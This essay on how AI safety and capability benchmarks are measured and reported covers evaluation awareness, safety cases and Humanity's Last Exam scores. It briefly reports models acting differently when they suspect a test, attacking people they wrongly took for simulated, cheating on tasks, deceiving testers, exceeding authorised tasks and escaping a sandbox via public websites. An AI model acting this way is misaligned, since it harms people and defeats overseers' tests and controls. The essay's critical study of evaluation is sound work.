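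To find out, evaluators have to measure how awareness of being tested changes a system's behaviour. For its latest safety report, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had affected a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

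A model that suspects a simulation might also behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But this suspicion doesn't reliably excuse misconduct, because it can be mistaken. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also described the people it was attacking as simulated, when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

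### Do safety scores measure safety?

Some safety scores mostly reflect general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of dozens of models from ordinary benchmarks, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Capability correlated strongly with scores on many of the safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety benchmarks, which is the practice the title describes.

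When scores on a safety benchmark correlate with general capability, they add little to what a model's other scores already show. The benchmark can still be useful, because a more capable model may really give people fewer false answers.

Later results suggest that greater capability can also go with worse conduct. In UK AISI's simulated challenges, the share of runs with an attempted attack rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have got past those obstacles. The trend was reversed among the Claude models released after Mythos 5. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that researchers still know little about how capability relates to safety, partly because organisations use different attacks, numbers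 of attempts and graders.

Low scores on dangerous-capability tests can also mislead, because weak elicitation can hide what a model can do. A better scaffold raised o3-mini's score on a coding benchmark by 22 points. On a hacking test, a gap that large could change whether a developer thinks a model needs extra safeguards. To rule out a danger, an evaluator has to try at least as hard as the people who might exploit it, and those people can keep trying with better tools long after the test.

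### Failing is stronger evidence than passing

One well-documented violation is enough to refute the claim that a model always stays within its permissions. No number of test runs without a violation can prove the claim, because the model may fail in a situation that nobody tried.

A developer can therefore act on a failed test without knowing how often the problem would occur in use. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Neither finding shows how many customers the model would have harmed, but both are good reasons to delay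 a release.

Some reported failures are false alarms. A grader can mistake a joke for a threat, or a scenario can leave it unclear what the agent is allowed to do. Evaluators can usually settle such cases by reading the transcript. Failures that the test missed are harder to find, because evaluators can't learn where to look from a clean set of transcripts.

A pass still has some value. If a developer would withhold any model that failed 5% of requests like those in the test, 1,000 independent trials without a failure are ample evidence that the tested model meets that standard for such requests.

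### Comparing models on safety

Safety scores are on firmer ground when people use them to compare models. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, applies the same tests to models from different developers. It covers 17 benchmarks, all with private items. The cheating benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are the results for three models, along with the share of attacks that got past their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse:

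| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical attacks that succeeded | Biological attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Faisal reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs. The rates are imprecise because there are only 25 scenarios. In the worst case, where a model either always or never cheats in each scenario, the standard error is about 5 points for Gemini 4 Neon and 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 55-point gap between them is still far too large to be due to chance. A company choosing between the two for unsupervised work has a strong reason to avoid Flash, and knowing the developer would not have helped it choose, because both models come from Google.

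The smaller gaps are less informative. The 0.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol could easily be due to chance, and in the worst case, the 7-point gap between Astra and Neon could be too.

Coming first doesn't make Astra safe, either. If it cheated at the same rate in ordinary use, it would cheat on about 80 of every 10,000 jobs. Some of those cases might be trivial and others expensive, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them. The Gray Swan figures show that attackers got past Astra's biological safeguards in nearly 3% of attempts, which matters more than cheating to someone worried about bioweapons.

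### Benchmarks in a safety case

The main argument for safety benchmarks is that they screen models cheaply. A developer can run the same suite on every version, hold back any that has become worse, and use expert attackers only on the versions that pass. Ulurmak and Kurban see different uses for benchmarks and red teaming, in which people search for failures. A benchmark can estimate how often a model fails on a fixed set of requests. Red teaming is better for discovering new failures, but it can't show how common they are, because the attackers keep changing the requests. They recommend using both, along with harmless tasks to check that the model hasn't simply become useless.

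Developers can combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. For a chatbot, the argument might be that the model can't give much help with a biological weapon, that its safeguards would block most attempts to get such help, and that monitoring would catch the rest in time. A dangerous-capability test supports the first claim, and red teaming supports the second. The third needs evidence from the monitoring system itself.

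The argument holds only if its parts are combined correctly. Suppose attackers get past a model's safeguards in 3% of attempts, and a monitor missed 10% of harmful replies in a separate test. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 0.3%. But an attack that disguises a request as harmless chemistry may get past the monitor as well. If all the successful attacks are of this kind and the monitor misses every one, the true rate is still 3%.

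Critics reply that a safety case can lend authority to a decision its writers have already made, especially when the developer writes it. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the hazards that led to the fire. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

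Developers can wrongly conclude that a model is safe because it has passed all its tests. One remedy is to pay an outside team to try to refute the safety case, which is the developer's argument that the model is safe. The developer would give the team the unpublished test results, access to the model without its safeguards, and enough time to look for failures that the developer's tests didn't cover.

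## What does one published score tell a reader?

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge in dozens of subjects. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best score on the full set was 8%. A reader comparing the two scores might conclude that AI went from failing nearly every question to getting three-quarters right in under two years.

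A reader learns from the claim which model took which test, what it scored and that it had tools. The reader still doesn't know which tools it had, how long it could think, who or what graded its answers, how many runs were averaged or how unanswered questions were counted. The score also depends on how the test's makers chose the questions.

### Why the first score was so low

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built HLE by offering $500,000 in prizes for questions that AI couldn't answer, and nearly 1,000 experts took part. The submission site tested each question on several leading models. A question that needed an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Specialists then reviewed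 these, and after some later removals the public set had 2,500 questions. The makers kept other questions private to check whether models had merely learned the public ones.

OpenAI's o1, which scored 8%, was one of the models used to screen the questions. Suppose a model always gets half of 10,000 candidate questions right and has a 10% chance on each of the rest. It would score about 55%. Screening with that model removes the 5,000 questions it always gets right and about 500 that it guesses correctly. It would then score about 10% on the remaining 4,500, even though the model hasn't changed, because the test now contains only questions it got wrong during screening.

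So o1's score of 8% is poor evidence of how much it knew, because its mistakes were used to pick the questions. A later model that was no more able than o1, but had different gaps, would have scored higher. o1 was also tested without tools, so its score should be compared with a later score without tools. Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, scored 60.9% without them.

Most of the progress is still real, since a model that answers three-quarters of these questions can do a great deal that the models of 2024 couldn't. But the size of the gain depends partly on where the benchmark's makers set the starting point when they screened the questions. Comparisons between later models are fairer because those models weren't used in the screening.

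### Wrong answers that passed the screen

Screening also selects for faulty questions, because a wrong reference answer makes a question look hard. Only about 19% of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for HLE produced one that the models failed. If just 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer, and all of those passed the screening, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that remained. Reviewers then had to catch them, but their instructions didn't require them to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

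FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, checked the answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, 2025). It had an AI agent compare the answers with published research, and experts then judged a sample of 150. Research directly contradicted 29% of the answers and supported 51%, and the rest depended on how the question was read. With a sample of 150, the margin of error on the 29% is about 7 percentage points either way.

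One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted about a thousandth of a second. Chemists also expect it to be a solid at room temperature, so it may not be a gas. The question is more a riddle than a test of chemistry, and an expert who ruled out oganesson for these reasons could be marked wrong.

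The makers' own estimate is lower, with experts disagreeing with 15.4% of the public answers. To get this figure, they had students from leading universities work through 200 questions, revised the set, and repeated the exercise with another 200. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's findings, gave about 18%. Some of the gap between 18% and 29% exists because the two groups counted different things, since an answer can conflict with a published paper and still be defensible.

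If 15.4% of the benchmark's answers are wrong and a model never matches a wrong one, it can't score above 84.6%. By the error formula, a score of 74.2% would then mean the model got about 88% of the sound questions right. That estimate is probably too high, because experts may disagree with an answer that is right, and a model with web access may find some of the benchmark's wrong answers online.

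### Can Fable 5.2's score be ranked against Opus 5.5's?

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in independent testing that October. That score isn't enough to conclude that Fable 5.2 is six points better.

The two numbers don't support that, because the model, the questions and the tester all differ. It isn't even clear which set a given model would score higher on. Removing questions with wrong answers in the answer key should raise scores, perhaps from 74% to 88% if that were the only change, but removing the easier questions would lower them. A model with 74.2% on the full set could therefore score well above 68% on HLE-Diamond, or below it.

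Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or beats Fable 5.1 on many evaluations, but that doesn't show how it compares with Fable 5.2, which is newer. To rank Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, somebody would have to run both on the same questions, with the same tools and the same grader.

### What a system card can settle

Developers usually put the conditions of a test in the system card, a long document that accompanies a release. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, puts the card for Fable 5.2 at 264 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published about ten weeks earlier, is a good example of how much such a document settles. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on HLE with tools, and these are the details behind that score:

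| Detail | What Anthropic states | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 2,500, some with images | The version, and any corrections |
| Tools | Web search, web fetch, code execution and tool calls from code | The prompts |
| Blocked websites | A list in an appendix | How often the model found answers anyway |
| Effort | Maximum by default, with at most 1 million tokens | How many questions reached the limit |
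| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | How often it marks wrongly |
| Runs | An average of five by default | A standard error for HLE |
| Missing answers | Nothing | How they counted |

This is much more detail than a headline gives, and the account of web access is particularly careful. Anthropic had found in internal testing that a model could use public websites to run its own code outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore let Fable 5.1 open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as in search results. Another model, Claude Opus 5, then read all the transcripts and flagged any in which Fable seemed to have found the answer on a page about HLE. Anthropic marked the answer wrong in confirmed cases.

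That rule can understate the model's knowledge, since the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without help. Without the number of cases, a reader can't tell whether the rule changed the score by a tenth of a point or by five points.

The precautions also cover only the web. HLE's public questions have been online since early 2025, and Fable 5.1's training data extend to June 2026, so the model may have learned some answers in training. Anthropic warns in the same card that it can't rule out some contamination of another benchmark, a set of recent mathematics problems. The HLE section has no such warning, although HLE had been public for much longer.

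The section also doesn't mention faulty questions. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says it had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark before using it, and dropped 34 of 200 programming tasks because their tests were unreliable. For HLE, it gives only the total number of questions, 2,500, so the 65.0% score presumably includes the disputed ones.

The choice of grader probably matters less for HLE than for other tests, because HLE's answers are short and leave less room for judgement. In a benchmark of long research reports, Anthropic notes, changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Still, Phan and colleagues used an OpenAI model to mark the HLE answers, so the early and later scores also had different graders.

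Missing answers are a more serious problem, because Fable's filters block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, and HLE has many biology questions. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The filters may explain much of that difference, though some of it could be chance. On HLE, Anthropic could have counted blocked questions as wrong or left them out.

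In a changelog to its June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that hands certain requests to an Opus model. If that happened during a benchmark run, Fable's score would partly reflect the Opus model's answers. Few exam questions would trigger this safeguard, which covers work on developing language models, but an evaluator should still state whether such hand-overs were switched on.

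### Why the old settings can't be carried over

Anthropic may not have tested Fable 5.2 in the same way as 5.1, since it has changed its test settings before. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the benchmark, an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens and compress its earlier work into a summary whenever it ran short of space. Fable 5.1 had a third as many tokens and could not make such summaries.

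The change makes progress hard to read:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

Fable 5.1 is ahead by 4.1 points without tools and by 0.3 with them. It may be better at answering from memory but hardly better at research. Or the tighter limit and restricted web access may have lowered its score with tools. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

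Effort is another setting to check for each model. Anthropic's default for 5.1 was the maximum, but more thinking doesn't always help. Aleinikov reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, at its second-highest setting and 45.7% at the highest, which cost three times as much per task. Anthropic also corrected an effort level in its June card after publication, so anyone who quotes a card should note its version.

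If the conditions for 5.1 and 5.2 did match, the improvement would be easy to interpret. The increase from 65.0% to 74.2% is 230 more correct answers out of 2,500. Even if each score came from a single run and the models had answered different questions of the same kind, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points, too small for chance to explain a gain of 9.2 points.

### What guidance asks developers to report

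In AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks like this one, NIST asks evaluators to measure the uncertainty in their results, share the details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. The HLE section for Fable 5.1 is reasonably good on the details but leaves out the uncertainty. The omission is odd because Anthropic gives standard errors for Terminal-Bench a few pages earlier. It could easily have reported the HLE score as 65.0% ± 1.9 points.

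Anthropic also doesn't say in the HLE section whether it tuned prompts or tools on HLE questions, a practice the International Network's guide advises against. It ran five trials at each of several effort levels, so it had plenty of chances to see what worked, but it chose the maximum effort for nearly every benchmark, which leaves less room for picking the best result.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out three requirements. *Internal validity* means the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. *External validity* means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. *Reproducibility* means others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

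An outsider could repeat much of the Fable 5.1 test, because the questions are public and Anthropic names the tools, limits and grader. But they would also need the exact prompts, and the web changes from week to week, so a score two points lower wouldn't show that Anthropic had made a mistake.

The EU's terms also apply only to evaluations of systemic risk, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so a developer can follow the code and still publish an exam score with hardly any explanation. Much of the evidence goes to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public, so a buyer may never see it.

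Publishing every transcript would let outsiders count the missing answers and check the grader, but it would also put thousands of worked HLE answers online, where later models could be trained on them. Developers could avoid this by publishing only the totals for questions blocked, cut off, refused and marked down for retrieval, which would reveal no answers.

### How much developers usually disclose

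Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is probably more informative than most. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at 30 developers and found only nine for which outsiders could learn how much of a test had been in a model's training data. Four of the nine had released their training data, and five had published their own overlap figures and methods. Readers had to trust the other 21 developers' scores without this information.

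*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 for what they reveal about how they build, test and distribute their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall doesn't directly measure how well companies explain their benchmark scores, because the index covers much more than benchmark reporting, and its criteria and the companies in it changed between the two years. But it does suggest that companies are unlikely to explain their scores more fully without pressure from buyers or regulators.

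### The strongest claim the facts support

Fable 5.2's score of 74% does not mean that it knows 74% of what experts know, because the questions were selected for having defeated older models, not to represent human knowledge. The score also does not mean that Fable 5.2 is nine times as good as the best model of early 2025, because that selection pushed the earlier model's score towards zero. Showing that Fable 5.2 can do an expert's work would require evidence from work, and in Hong's test on Epoch AI's own tasks the model fell short of what the organisation expects of an employee.

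A careful writer could say that Anthropic reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam. The writer could add that the exam is a set of hard academic questions chosen because the models of 2024 couldn't answer them, and that its makers estimate experts would dispute about 15% of the reference answers.
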